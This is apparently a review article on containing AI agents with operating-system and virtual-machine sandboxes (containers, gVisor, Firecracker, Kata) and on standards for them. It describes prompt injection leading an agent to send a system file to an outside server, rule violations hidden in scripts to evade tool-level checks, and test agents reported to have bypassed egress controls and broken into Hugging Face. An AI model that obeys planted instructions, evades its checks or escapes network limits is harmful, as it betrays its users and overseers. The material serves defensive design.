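# Containment standards for AI agents below the framework level

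## Agents, frameworks and the software beneath them

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as by running commands, editing files and calling network services. Containment means limiting what the agent can reach, so that any damage from a mistake or an attack stays within boundaries set in advance. Developers can build these limits into the agent's own software or place them lower down, in the operating system or virtual machine it runs on. Most coding agents combine the two approaches, and no common standard yet specifies what the lower layers should guarantee.

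A model by itself only produces text. The software around it turns that text into actions in a loop. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a loop in which, roughly, the agent receives a goal, reasons over the available material, picks a tool and its arguments, reads the result, and repeats the process until it judges the goal met. Because each result goes back into the model's context, text that the agent reads can change what it does next. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, file or log that the agent is likely to open.

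A framework is the software that runs an agent's loop, gives the model its tools and passes on its actions. Many engineers call it a harness. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) requires a harness to have four things: the loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, reserve "framework" for libraries that developers use to build agents, such as LangChain, and "harness" for finished products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The difference hardly matters for containment because both sit above the operating system, so one word can serve for both.

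### One task, seen from five layers

Suppose a developer asks an agent to copy a code repository from a server, install the outside packages it needs and run its tests. The model writes three short commands, but most of the code that then runs came from neither the model nor the framework. Package managers can run install scripts that strangers wrote, and the tests can contain any code the repository's contributors put in them.

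The framework is an ordinary program. It checks the model's request against its rules and, if the rules allow the request, starts a shell to run the command. The operating system manages each running program as a process with its own memory, and a process can start other processes, called its children. Here the shell starts git, then a package manager, then a test runner, and any of these may start dozens more.

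Neither an agent nor its framework can access the disk or the network card directly. The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, so they must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start a program or make a connection. The kernel controls memory, files, devices and processes. A program's request to the kernel is called a system call, which the Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel".

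In a cloud data centre, the kernel often runs inside a virtual machine, called a guest. A hypervisor is software that runs these guests, each with its own kernel, and provides them with memory and virtual devices. When the package manager saves a file, the guest kernel turns the system call into a request to write certain blocks of a virtual disk, and the hypervisor receives only that request. Below the hypervisor is the hardware, which includes physical memory, devices and the processor that keeps programs, kernels and guests apart.

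| Layer | How the repository task appears there | What is no longer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Three tool calls, with the text of three commands | What the commands do once they have started |
| Process | A shell, git, a package manager, install scripts, a test runner and their children | Why each one started |
| Kernel | System calls that open files, start programs and connect to addresses | The developer's request and the model's reasoning |
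| Hypervisor | Disk-block requests, network packets, use of memory and processor time | File names, and which program made the request |
| Hardware | Instructions, memory accesses, device transfers | Nearly everything that would give them a meaning |

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried a hostile version of almost the same task. They told an agent to clone and build a C project whose instructions led, through a web page, to a planted command. The agent sent a system file to an outside server as if this were part of the build. Their monitor recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. To flag the episode, it needed both the kernel activity and the agent's decrypted traffic to its model. It gave both to a second language model, which identified the actions as inconsistent with the task.

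### Boundaries and what they rest on

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. Its isolation boundary is the interface that this code would have to break through to reach the host (the machine and operating system running the sandbox) or other workloads. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by where that boundary lies. Containers share the host's kernel, so their boundary is the kernel's interface. A language runtime such as WebAssembly has its boundary inside the runtime. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and hostile code would have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine.

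Prasakis also separates the boundary to the host from the boundary to the network. A sandbox can be strong at one and open at the other. For example, a test suite that never gets out of its virtual machine can still send the repository's secrets to an outsider if nothing restricts egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox. The best-known failure so far began at the network boundary. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls on outside connections and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

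Every boundary depends on other components working, which security engineers collectively call the trusted computing base. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, includes all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. If the framework does the checking in the repository example, the base includes the framework, its code for parsing shell commands, the kernel and the machine. If the kernel does the checking instead, the base can exclude the framework. Podala Narasimha takes this approach for agents that manage computer clusters, treating the kernel, the container runtime and the policy engines as trusted, and the model, the agent's process and all the code it generates as untrusted. This is a design argument without measurements, and it deliberately makes the harsh assumption that an attacker already controls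 the agent.

### Why a check inside the framework can fail

Anthropic documents the limits of Claude Code's permission rules in detail. In Manual mode, a request to run `npm test`, a common command for starting a test suite, brings up a prompt, and the user can save a rule to avoid being asked again. The rule matches the text of the command, so a rule against one command can miss the same program in a different form. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules that forbid reading a particular file cover the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a Python or Node script that opens the file itself, and a test suite is usually a script of this kind.

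According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the agent can reach the same file through its built-in tools or through the shell and the processes the shell starts. A control on the first route does not automatically cover the second.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different systems detect rule violations, using 38 rules from real projects, such as a ban on committing code before the tests have run. For each rule, a coding agent produced two harmless sequences of actions and three violations. One violation broke the rule directly through a tool call, another put the forbidden act in a script, and the third hid it behind a command that looked innocent. Three kinds of check at the tool call (a language model as judge, pattern matching, and tracking of data between tools) detected between 34 and 40 per cent of the 114 violations. The ActPlane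 system, which enforces its rules in the kernel, detected 77 per cent. All the systems performed about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-level checks detected almost none of the hidden ones.

The benchmark's designers also built ActPlane, and they chose the indirect routes because tool-level checks do not cover them. The figures are good evidence that the gap exists, but they do not measure what share of everyday agent work it affects, although two of the three commands in the repository example exist to run other people's code.

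Another weakness is the lack of a common approach. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven agent products, mostly for coding, and found eleven different approaches to safety. Codex has rules written in Starlark, a small programming language, and a sandbox for each major operating system. Google's Gemini CLI keeps its sandbox policies in another format. Claude Code's sandbox is optional. Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw and Pi have no built-in sandbox. Pi's developers deliberately left one out, arguing that users would mistake a partial sandbox inside the program for real protection. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, likewise found that OpenCode's security consists of permission checks within the agent's own logic.

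The same `npm test` command therefore needs the user's approval in one product and runs without it in another, with the user's full access to the machine. Copying has narrowed some differences. Codex, for example, adopted the names of Claude Code's hooks (the points where a user's own scripts can intervene) almost word for word. The products also have the operating system in common, but they have no shared library where someone could add one good check for all of them. In roughly four million lines of code, Barbaste and colleagues found no product whose runtime imports a general-purpose agent library.

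### What moving the check lower changes

The clearest benefit of setting limits below the framework is that they cover everything the agent starts. According to OpenAI's documentation, git, package managers and test runners that Codex launches inherit the limits of its sandbox. The kernel applies the same file restriction to an install script as to the shell that started it, regardless of how the command was written. Kernel interfaces also change far more slowly than agent products, so an organisation need not rewrite its limits with every product release.

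Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a kernel rule matching the program name `git` does not cover a different program that does the same job. That program's file writes and network connections remain visible to the kernel, so limits on files and network addresses are more reliable than limits on program names.

*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, argues that a check on system calls alone cannot distinguish a file write that follows from sound reasoning from one that follows from a poisoned memory. Checking the meaning of a tool call is also insufficient, because it does not control the processes the tool starts. The paper proposes judging the intention first, then installing the resulting list of permitted calls in the kernel.

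ActPlane's survey of instruction files gives some idea of how large the loss is. Its 64 projects contained 1,361 rules for agents, and 83 per cent of these concerned something observable in the system. That figure overstates what the lower layers can enforce, since it includes rules that require inspecting a file's contents. ActPlane could enforce 607 rules at the kernel, or 45 per cent. Only about a quarter of the observable rules were specific enough to apply as written; the others depended on the project or the task, for instance on which command "the test suite" referred to. Many were about good working habits, however, and containment requires less. For the repository task, it may be enough to let the agent write to only one folder and reach only one package server, and to give it no passwords, though somebody still has to know which folder and server to allow.

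Agents also find it hard to interpret a refusal that comes from below the framework. When Zheng and colleagues removed the explanations from ActPlane's refusals, it still detected 75 per cent of the violations. But the agent then complied in only 31 per cent of those cases, compared with 98 per cent when the refusals included explanations.

A check that the kernel carries out can still depend on which framework runs above it. Claude Code, for example, sets up its own sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without one, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, though administrators can turn this into a hard failure. The sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes, while the built-in file tools stay under the permission rules. The kernel therefore enforces the sandbox's limits only if the framework sets them up. Removing that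 dependence requires something outside the agent to create the sandbox first. It often also requires a supervisor, a component that applies policy to the agent's file, network and credential requests.

Leaving users to decide whether to sandbox their agents has not worked especially well either. In an informal survey of 68 coding-agent users by Prasakis, fewer than 40 per cent ran their agents in a sandbox. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and came mainly from Prasakis's own professional and university contacts, though that group is, if anything, likely to be more careful than most.

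### Two kinds of standard

"Standardising isolation" can mean writing either an interface standard or a security standard. An interface standard specifies how software requests and uses a sandbox. The *interface standard* entry (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term more generally, in terms of compatibility at the points where products connect. A security standard specifies what a sandbox must prevent and how to assess whether it does.

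Two suppliers can offer sandboxes that accept exactly the same requests: start from this disk image, run `npm test`, return the output, delete everything. One might run the tests in a container on a kernel shared with other customers, and the other in a virtual machine with its own kernel. Because both conform fully to the interface, a framework could switch between them without a change to its code, but the developer could not tell from this which would better withstand a hostile install script. Conversely, two sandboxes can meet the same security requirements but need different code to operate them.

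The two kinds of standard also need different evidence. An engineer can test an interface by making requests and comparing the responses with the specification. Before testing a security requirement, people have to agree on who the attacker is, which parts belong to the trusted computing base, and how long an assessment stays valid as attacks improve.

Common standards for the isolation beneath agent frameworks would aim to keep the limits on an agent the same whichever framework runs it. They could cover how software requests and uses a sandbox, what the sandbox has to prevent, or both. Whether to standardize the first is a separate question from whether to standardize the second.

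## Containers and gVisor

A Linux container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel applies extra restrictions. A program called a container runtime sets up these restrictions by combining several older kernel features, and whoever configures the runtime can loosen or omit any of them. Docker, the best-known tool for running containers, uses a runtime called runc by default. The OCI runtime specification, an industry standard, defines the format of runc's configuration.

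### The parts of a container

Namespaces control what a process can see. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* describes a namespace as a wrapper around a system-wide resource that makes the processes inside appear to have their own copy. Linux has eight types, including ones for process IDs, mounted file systems, network devices and user identities. In the repository example, the test runner sees only the processes in its own container, and the path `/` leads to the container's file tree instead of the host's.

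Control groups, or cgroups, limit the resources a group of processes can use, such as memory and processor time, and how many processes the group can contain. Without a limit on the number of processes, a test suite that keeps starting child processes can bring the whole machine to a halt.

Capabilities are the separate powers of root, the administrator account. One lets a process reconfigure the network, for example, and another lets it load code into the kernel. A runtime normally drops most of them, so a program running as root in a container can do much less than one running as root on the host.

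Seccomp filters the system calls that a process can make. Docker's default filter is an allowlist that blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls, including those that mount file systems or restart the machine. A program that tries a blocked call gets a permission error. The filter can check which call a program makes and the call's numeric arguments, but it cannot read a file name stored in the program's memory. It can therefore stop a program from opening files altogether, but it cannot block only a particular file.

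Mandatory access control can make that distinction. AppArmor and SELinux, the two main systems on Linux, check each access against a profile for the program and can deny access that ordinary file permissions would allow. Docker applies a default profile from one or the other depending on the Linux distribution, according to DevPath's *MAC and Seccomp*, so the same container can run under different rules on two machines.

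Containers add little delay once they are running. *AgentBound* (2025) put the servers that supply agents with tools into containers and timed simple operations, such as reading a file. The container added an average of 0.29 milliseconds on Debian Linux and 0.6 milliseconds on macOS. Nearly all the delay came from starting the container.

### A file-open call in a container

Suppose the test runner opens `package.json`, the file that lists a JavaScript project's dependencies. It passes the file's path to the `openat` system call. The seccomp filter allows the call because almost every program needs it. The kernel looks up the path in the container's own file tree, checks the file's permissions against the user's identity, and checks the AppArmor or SELinux profile if there is one. It then returns a file descriptor, a number that the test runner uses to read the file.

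The host's kernel carries out all of these steps for every container on the machine, and it stores the namespaces, filters and profiles in its own memory. An attacker who takes control of the kernel through a bug therefore controls the restrictions on every container, however carefully they are configured. The developers of gVisor, which competes with plain containers, describe a workload in such a container as "only one system call away from host compromise".

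*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five sandbox products for running AI-written code. It counts roughly 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel over the two years to May 2026, against 11 in the five isolation engines beneath the products. The kernel figure exaggerates the danger, because kernel developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security, and many of the bugs are in drivers that a container cannot reach. Even so, a single exploitable bug that can be reached from the container is enough for an attacker.

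A default filter can sometimes protect machines from a kernel bug before they all have the corrected kernel. In 2026 a bug was found in the kernel's cryptography interface, which programs reach by opening a special type of socket, and Docker blocked that socket type in its default filter. Because the filter differs between releases, a standard that relied on it would have to name a version or maintain its own list.

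The runtime is also part of the trusted computing base. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classed 13 of the 16 vulnerabilities in runc's whole history as container escapes, including all four from those two years. Many came from the way runc mounts files while setting up a container.

### How much depends on configuration

One of the five products, Daytona, starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode. This turns off the default seccomp filter and AppArmor. It also rules out user namespaces and a setting that stops programs from gaining extra privileges. Operators cannot restore any of these protections without editing Daytona's source code, although runc supports all of them when configured to use them. Daytona also sets no limit on the number of processes. A buyer could not infer these gaps from the fact that Daytona uses containers. The tests covered default installations on a single Ubuntu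 server, and a later release may behave differently.

Most of these settings are easy to write into a standard, as the table shows.

| Mechanism | What a standard could require | What each deployment still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | A separate set for each sandbox, with root inside mapped to an unprivileged user on the host | Which host folders and networks to share |
| Control groups | A finite limit on memory, processor time and processes | The size of each limit |
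| Capabilities | A short permitted list, and no privileged mode | Exceptions for tools that need more |
| Seccomp | A dated list of permitted calls, active by default | Exceptions, and how soon to adopt a new list |
| AppArmor or SELinux | An active profile with agreed minimum rules | Which system to use, and rules for particular folders |

Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, already has rules of this kind. For agents, Podala Narasimha recommends its "restricted" profile, which forbids privileged containers, use of the host's namespaces and direct mounts of host folders. The same design runs agents' code as an ordinary user, drops every capability and makes the system disk read-only.

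A container that meets all these requirements still shares the host's kernel, so a standard that accepted containers for hostile code would also need to set a deadline for installing kernel fixes. The machine's operator, not the runtime's maker, would have to meet that deadline.

### Lighter tools on developers' machines

Many agents run directly on a developer's laptop, where the overhead of a container for every command can outweigh its benefit. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agents' code, argues this using the example of a Python script that finishes in 50 milliseconds. Several lighter tools apply kernel restrictions without a container image or a background service.

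Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program restrict itself and everything it starts, without administrator rights. Its purpose is to limit "ambient rights", such as general access to the file system or network (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). An agent framework could use it to let a shell read the whole repository but write to only one folder. When a test runner started from that shell opens `package.json`, the kernel checks the Landlock rules as well as its usual ones. Landlock's network rules work by port number rather than address, so Landlock alone cannot restrict a package manager to one server.

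Newer kernels support more kinds of Landlock restriction than older ones. Programs usually apply as many as the running kernel supports, because refusing to start would annoy users. As a result, the same policy can protect less on an older machine, possibly without the user noticing. A standard could list the mandatory restrictions and require the sandbox to stop if any are missing.

Bubblewrap is a small command-line tool that builds a sandbox from namespaces. Whoever starts it lists the folders to make visible inside the sandbox and can cut off the network entirely. It has no list of permitted hosts, as *Sandlock* points out, and no way to program policy changes while the code is running. Bubblewrap normally requires that ordinary users can create user namespaces, which Linux has allowed since version 3.8. Some distributions, including Ubuntu, now restrict this because it exposes more of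 the kernel to attack, so Bubblewrap may need extra setup there.

The equivalent on macOS is Seatbelt, its built-in sandbox. A profile sets which files and network connections a program may use, and the kernel enforces it on the program and its children. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Apple publishes no full specification of the profile language and has deprecated the command that applies a profile, so a standards body could hardly require particular Seatbelt rules. It could instead require a result, such as that a sandboxed process cannot write outside the project folder, and test for it on both systems.

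These tools share a kernel with everything else on the laptop, including the developer's browser and saved passwords. This may be acceptable for an agent that makes careless mistakes, but a hostile install script with a working kernel exploit could escape the sandbox.

### A second kernel in an ordinary program

gVisor, an open-source project that Google started, places another kernel between the sandboxed programs and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program. Its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors, and reimplemented Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems and networking. gVisor comes as a runtime called runsc that can take runc's place, so existing container images usually need no changes. In Kubernetes, an operator can select it with the RuntimeClass setting.

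In gVisor, the test runner makes the same `openat` call for `package.json`. An interception layer catches the call before the host's kernel can act on it. The default layer is Systrap, which *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) introduced as a faster alternative to an older method, ptrace. Systrap uses seccomp to redirect calls to the Sentry instead of refusing them.

The Sentry looks up the path in its own file system. If the file exists only inside the sandbox, such as in a temporary folder, the Sentry can handle the request alone. In gVisor's original design, the Sentry is not allowed to open files on the host's disk, so it sends those requests to the Gofer, a separate process with slightly more privilege that manages the container's files. The Gofer opens the file and can pass back a descriptor, which the Sentry uses to read and write directly, as gVisor's *Resource Model* explains.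 Finally, the Sentry gives the test runner a file number.

The host's kernel still opens a file, but at the Gofer's request. gVisor's *Security Model* rules out passing any system call straight through, so the test runner never chooses the exact arguments that reach the host. A program that requests its own process ID causes no host call, because the Sentry keeps its own list of processes.

The Sentry still needs some host calls, for tasks such as timing and coordinating its threads. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 84 on its permitted list, whereas Docker's default filter allows 361 unconditionally. The list had 55 in an early log in *Gvisor inside* (2018), so it has grown by about half. The count is a crude measure, since one complicated call can be riskier than ten simple ones. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked 14 kernel features that past attacks had used. Five were reachable from gVisor,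 compared with 11 from Daytona's privileged container, though a reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable.

To break out, an attacker would generally need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can still use. Consistent with this, none of the three gVisor vulnerabilities published in the two years to May 2026 allowed an escape to the host, though two leaked information about it. The low count could also mean that few people have looked, although gVisor's developers continuously test the Sentry with malformed input.

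gVisor does not defend against attacks that read secrets through the timing of shared hardware, and it leaves limits on memory and processor use to the host's control groups. Nor does it protect what the operator has deliberately placed in the sandbox. If the repository folder is writable, an install script can delete it.

### Settings that change gVisor's boundary

Several gVisor options give the Sentry more access to the host. Directfs lets it open host files without going through the Gofer, relying on Linux's own file isolation instead. Host networking lets it create network sockets on the host. Another option forwards requests to the host's Nvidia graphics driver, which adds the driver to the trusted computing base. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agent frameworks in gVisor, with Docker running inside one of the sandboxes. For this they enabled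 raw network access and communication through the host's local sockets.

Other settings are less dangerous than they look. Perot and Chen ran one agent as root and gave another container every capability. In gVisor, these privileges apply only to the Sentry's imitation of Linux, so neither setting gives the program root access to the host.

A standard written around particular Linux mechanisms would be a poor fit for gVisor. For instance, gVisor would score worse for having a harmless root user. The standard might also require an AppArmor profile, but runsc discards that setting, and operators cannot restore it without changing the source code. For gVisor, a standard could more usefully specify the largest permitted set of host calls, keep host networking and host sockets off by default, and require suppliers to declare any graphics access. The operator would still choose which folders to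 share and whether the work needs an exception.

### What gVisor costs

Pure computation runs at almost full speed because gVisor doesn't intercept ordinary processor instructions. A program slows down when it makes system calls, which are its requests to the kernel. gVisor (2021) published figures from the Chinese payments company Ant, measured before Systrap, that put the overhead of a system call at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 70 on plain Linux. The charts in gVisor's *Performance Guide* mostly use the slower ptrace method on old machines, so they don't reliably show current speed.

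*Nanvix* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested a gVisor release from May 2025. A small web request and its reply took 387 microseconds in gVisor, about three times the 121 microseconds they took in an ordinary process.

File access is a weak spot for gVisor, and *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) examined it early in the project. According to gVisor (2023), Directfs more than doubled the speed of one common file query, but real workloads finished only 12 per cent sooner. Google Cloud explains that gVisor can cache aggressively when the sandbox has sole control of a file system, but must check for changes on every access when a folder is shared from outside. File access is therefore slower when a developer shares an existing copy of the repository with the sandbox.

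*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, puts the slowdown at 20 to 40 per cent for sequential file reads, plus 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection. It considers both negligible because the agents wait 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response. This reasoning is convincing for agents that mainly call a model, but less so for agents that install packages or run tests, since both tasks can involve thousands of file operations with no model call in between.

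Start-up times depend on what the tester includes. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), another paper about a competing product, measured 0.68 seconds for gVisor and 0.57 seconds for a normal Docker container. *Nanvix* timed a new sandbox from the arrival of a web request to the reply, including network setup. The median was 161 milliseconds for gVisor and about 3 milliseconds for a plain process, but the slowest 1% of gVisor starts took nearly 1.2 seconds or more.

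Bursts were harder still for gVisor. When every request in a replayed cloud workload needed a new sandbox, one server could sustain only about 9 requests a second with gVisor, against 43 with systems that booted a small virtual machine for each request. *Nanvix* attributes the limit to competition for the host's resources rather than a shortage of memory. The paper calls the test slightly pathological because cloud services normally keep some sandboxes running, but a company that trains millions of agents may come close to those conditions.

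Recent figures for memory use per sandbox are hard to find. Each sandbox needs a mostly fixed amount for the Sentry, plus some for every open file and connection. Memory allocation is slower because gVisor has to map memory twice, from the program to the Sentry and from the Sentry to the host. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found that gVisor slowed down further as more memory-intensive programs started on the same machine, because they competed for a lock in the host's kernel. gVisor's separate kernel keeps programs from calling the host directly, but sandboxes on the same machine still share the host's kernel.

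### Where programs still break

Any Linux feature that gVisor's developers have not reimplemented is missing from the sandbox. The largest recent test comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 74,379 coding tasks under both runc and gVisor. At first, 86.78 per cent passed under runc and 85.18 per cent under gVisor. After Tencent's engineers fixed the problems they found, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91 per cent.

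The final figure shows parity on the tasks the engineers had been working on. The original gap of 1.6 percentage points is probably a better estimate for unfamiliar code. That gap was also uneven, with a few projects accounting for many of the failures.

One gVisor bug made a popular terminal program use 96.6 per cent of a processor core while idle. Another project failed because gVisor lacked a system call for copying data between files. Other failures had causes outside gVisor. An Android build that often broke in gVisor also failed in five of seven runs under runc, because two parts of the build were using the same folder at once. gVisor's slower system calls made this conflict more likely but did not cause it.

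Some gaps affect the tools around the sandbox. Perot and Chen had to assign fixed network addresses because Docker Compose, which starts groups of containers, looks up names in a way gVisor does not support. Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project for running agents. Its *gVisor Isolation* documentation warns that the usual method of forwarding a network port to a container does not work and supplies a separate router instead.

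An interface standard could reduce these surprises by listing the system calls, special files and network functions that every sandbox must support. The failures at Tencent would be a good place to start because they come from software that agents run. The list would need limits, though, since each extra Linux feature adds code to the Sentry that an attacker might exploit.

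## MicroVMs and WebAssembly

A virtual machine runs a complete Linux kernel inside the sandbox, so nobody has to reimplement Linux's features, as gVisor's developers do. In *Seven Years of Firecracker*, Brooker (2025) writes that Amazon Web Services (AWS) chose virtual machines for its customers' code partly because the guest kernel can offer all its features without weakening the boundary to the host. A microVM is a virtual machine with few emulated devices, built to start fast and use little memory. WebAssembly, by contrast, gives the code no operating system.

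### How a virtual machine opens a file

Most modern processors have a separate mode for running guests. In this mode, a guest kernel manages its own programs much as it would on a real machine, but the hypervisor controls which memory the guest has. The processor translates every memory address twice. It uses the guest kernel's tables to turn a program's address into a location in the guest's apparent memory, then uses the hypervisor's tables to turn that into a location in the machine's real memory. No address in the guest leads to memory that the hypervisor has not given it.

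On Linux, the hypervisor usually has two parts. KVM, a component of the host's kernel, runs guests in the processor's special mode. A virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program, sets up each guest and emulates its devices, such as a disk and a network card.

When the test runner in the repository example opens `package.json`, its `openat` call goes to the guest kernel, which looks up the path in its own file system and checks the permissions. If the file's data is already in the guest's memory, the host is not involved. Otherwise, the guest kernel puts a request for the disk blocks it needs into a queue in memory and notifies the virtual disk.

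The notification causes an exit, in which the processor leaves guest mode and returns control to KVM. According to *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM*, KVM handles most exits itself but passes those that concern devices to the monitor. The monitor reads the request, checks that the blocks lie within the virtual disk, and fetches them from a file on the host with ordinary system calls. It then copies the data into the guest's memory and signals that the request is complete.

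A hostile install script that took full control of the guest kernel would still need a flaw in KVM, the monitor or the processor to reach the host. But, as with gVisor, the script could delete a repository it is allowed to write to.

### Firecracker's small monitor

Firecracker is an open-source virtual machine monitor that AWS released in 2018. AWS built it for Lambda, which runs customers' short programs on demand. Lambda originally ran each customer's programs in containers, on virtual machines not shared with other customers. According to *Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020), this made it hard to fill each server efficiently, and AWS wanted a virtual machine with low enough overhead to use for every program.

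Firecracker has low overhead mainly because its developers left out many features. It had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a general-purpose monitor that often runs with KVM, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). Firecracker has no USB, display or sound devices. Its disk and network devices use virtio, a set of interfaces designed for virtual machines, so the monitor doesn't have to emulate the quirks of real hardware. The developers wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors.

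Small monitors tend to grow, however. In 2020 Firecracker had no PCI bus, which computers usually use to find and configure their devices. Later versions support one, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists a flaw in that code, *CVE-2026-5747* (2026). A user with root access in the guest could crash the monitor and, under further conditions, possibly run code on the host. AWS has fixed the flaw, but a standard that approved Firecracker only by name would not have distinguished the affected versions from the others. A standard could instead require suppliers to declare the version and every device they turn on.

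A companion program called the jailer confines the monitor before the guest starts. It uses the same kernel features as a container, including namespaces and control groups. Firecracker also has a seccomp filter, which in 2020 allowed only 24 system calls and 30 device commands, according to USENIX's *Musings* (2020). An attacker who broke out of the guest would therefore still be inside a tightly restricted process. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), which discloses a flaw in the jailer, describes the jailer as a second line of defence.

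Operators can run Firecracker without the jailer. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents an open-source sandbox that gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM and keeps the seccomp filter, but Ghosh acknowledges that it does not yet use the jailer. A buyer comparing products that all advertise "Firecracker isolation" might not know to ask about the jailer, and a standard could make it mandatory.

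KVM is part of the Linux kernel, not Firecracker, so operators still have to patch the host's kernel. KVM also contains some of the defences against attacks that read secrets through the processor's timing. Others depend on how the operator configures the machine, and AWS publishes recommended settings. Operators have less to do than with plain containers, since far less of the host's kernel is exposed to the guest, but a certificate for the monitor alone could not cover their remaining duties.

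### Snapshots and copied secrets

Booting a kernel is often a small part of preparing a sandbox. The repository example also needs git, a package manager and perhaps hundreds of installed packages. Firecracker can save a snapshot of a running virtual machine's memory, processor state and device state to a file, then start any number of copies from it. Brooker says that starting Linux and a PostgreSQL database from scratch probably takes a couple of hundred milliseconds, and that restoring a snapshot is orders of magnitude faster.

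The copies can share memory pages that none of them has changed. When one copy writes to a page, it gets its own version, so the copies cannot alter each other's data. Sharing pages saves a lot of memory when a company runs the same agent task many times in parallel. However, sharing even read-only pages can make timing attacks easier, so operators may want to limit sharing to one customer's sandboxes.

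A snapshot also copies data that should be unique. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) identifies two problems: the saved memory may hold secrets, and microVMs restored from the same snapshot may generate identical identifiers or encryption keys. If an agent framework had logged in to a package server before the snapshot, every restored microVM would start with the same login token in memory.

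AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells developers to create identifiers, secrets and random values only after a copy starts. AWS also supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for programs that would otherwise repeat random values. Network connections opened before the snapshot may also need reopening. Whoever builds the image is partly responsible for these steps, so two operators with identical monitors can have different security. A standard could require fresh randomness at every restore and ban credentials from shared snapshots. A tester could check for fresh randomness by starting two copies and comparing their output.

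### What the start-up figures measure

In their 2020 paper, Agache and colleagues reported that a Firecracker microVM booted in about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the time to process its configuration requests. Each microVM added about 3 MB of memory overhead, compared with 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor, another small monitor, and 131 MB for QEMU. These differences matter at Lambda's scale. A server with a terabyte of memory could hold about 8,000 programs of 128 MB each. Running that many would add about 24 GB of overhead with Firecracker, while QEMU's overhead would fill the terabyte.

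Firecracker's project page currently gives a boot time under 125 milliseconds, a memory overhead under 5 MiB and a maximum of 150 new microVMs per second on one host. These are limits the developers commit to staying within rather than typical results, so Firecracker has not necessarily become heavier since 2020. An older version of Firecracker's *Specification* measures boot time from when the monitor receives the instruction to boot until the guest's first program starts. The test machine has two processors, 256 MiB of memory and a kernel tuned for Firecracker. The memory overhead covers only the monitor, not the guest's kernel or programs.

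Users of agents wait considerably longer than that. In *The box an agent runs in*, Adwankar examined the microVM behind the hosted version of Claude Code from the inside. The first program started after about 430 milliseconds and the agent's software after about 6.4 seconds. This is one person's examination of one service, but it suggests that the choice of isolation accounts for little of the delay. A standard that set a maximum start time would have to specify which of these two events it applies to.

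Disk access was Firecracker's main weakness in 2020, when it managed about 13,000 small disk operations a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. The limit could slow package installation in the repository task, although the guest kernel keeps recently used files in memory and can serve them without an exit.

### Kata Containers and the large clouds

Most developers package software as container images and start them with container tools, which cannot boot a virtual machine. Kata Containers, an open-source project, connects these tools to virtual machines. A developer commenting on LWN's *The Firecracker virtual machine monitor* (2019) described it as the "glue" that lets Docker and Kubernetes use a virtual machine for isolation, with a setting that determines which virtual machine monitor to use.

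Kata replaces runc and accepts the same kind of configuration. When Kubernetes requests a new container, Kata starts a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel and a small helper program. Kata gives the guest access to the container's files through a shared folder or a virtual disk, and sends the configuration to the helper. The helper then uses namespaces and control groups to create an ordinary container inside the guest. The guest's kernel, rather than the host's, performs the usual container checks on the test runner's `openat` call.

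Kubernetes groups containers that work together into pods, and Kata normally creates one virtual machine per pod, so containers in the same pod share a guest kernel. If an operator put an agent's shell and a program holding the agent's passwords in separate containers in the same pod, a kernel exploit run from the shell could reach the passwords. A requirement for "a separate kernel" would need to specify whose code may share it.

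The choice of monitor also affects Kata's security and features, so two installations that accept the same container image can still differ in both. Firecracker, for example, cannot share a host folder with the guest, so Kata has to supply the container's files as a virtual disk. QEMU can share folders, but users have to trust far more code.

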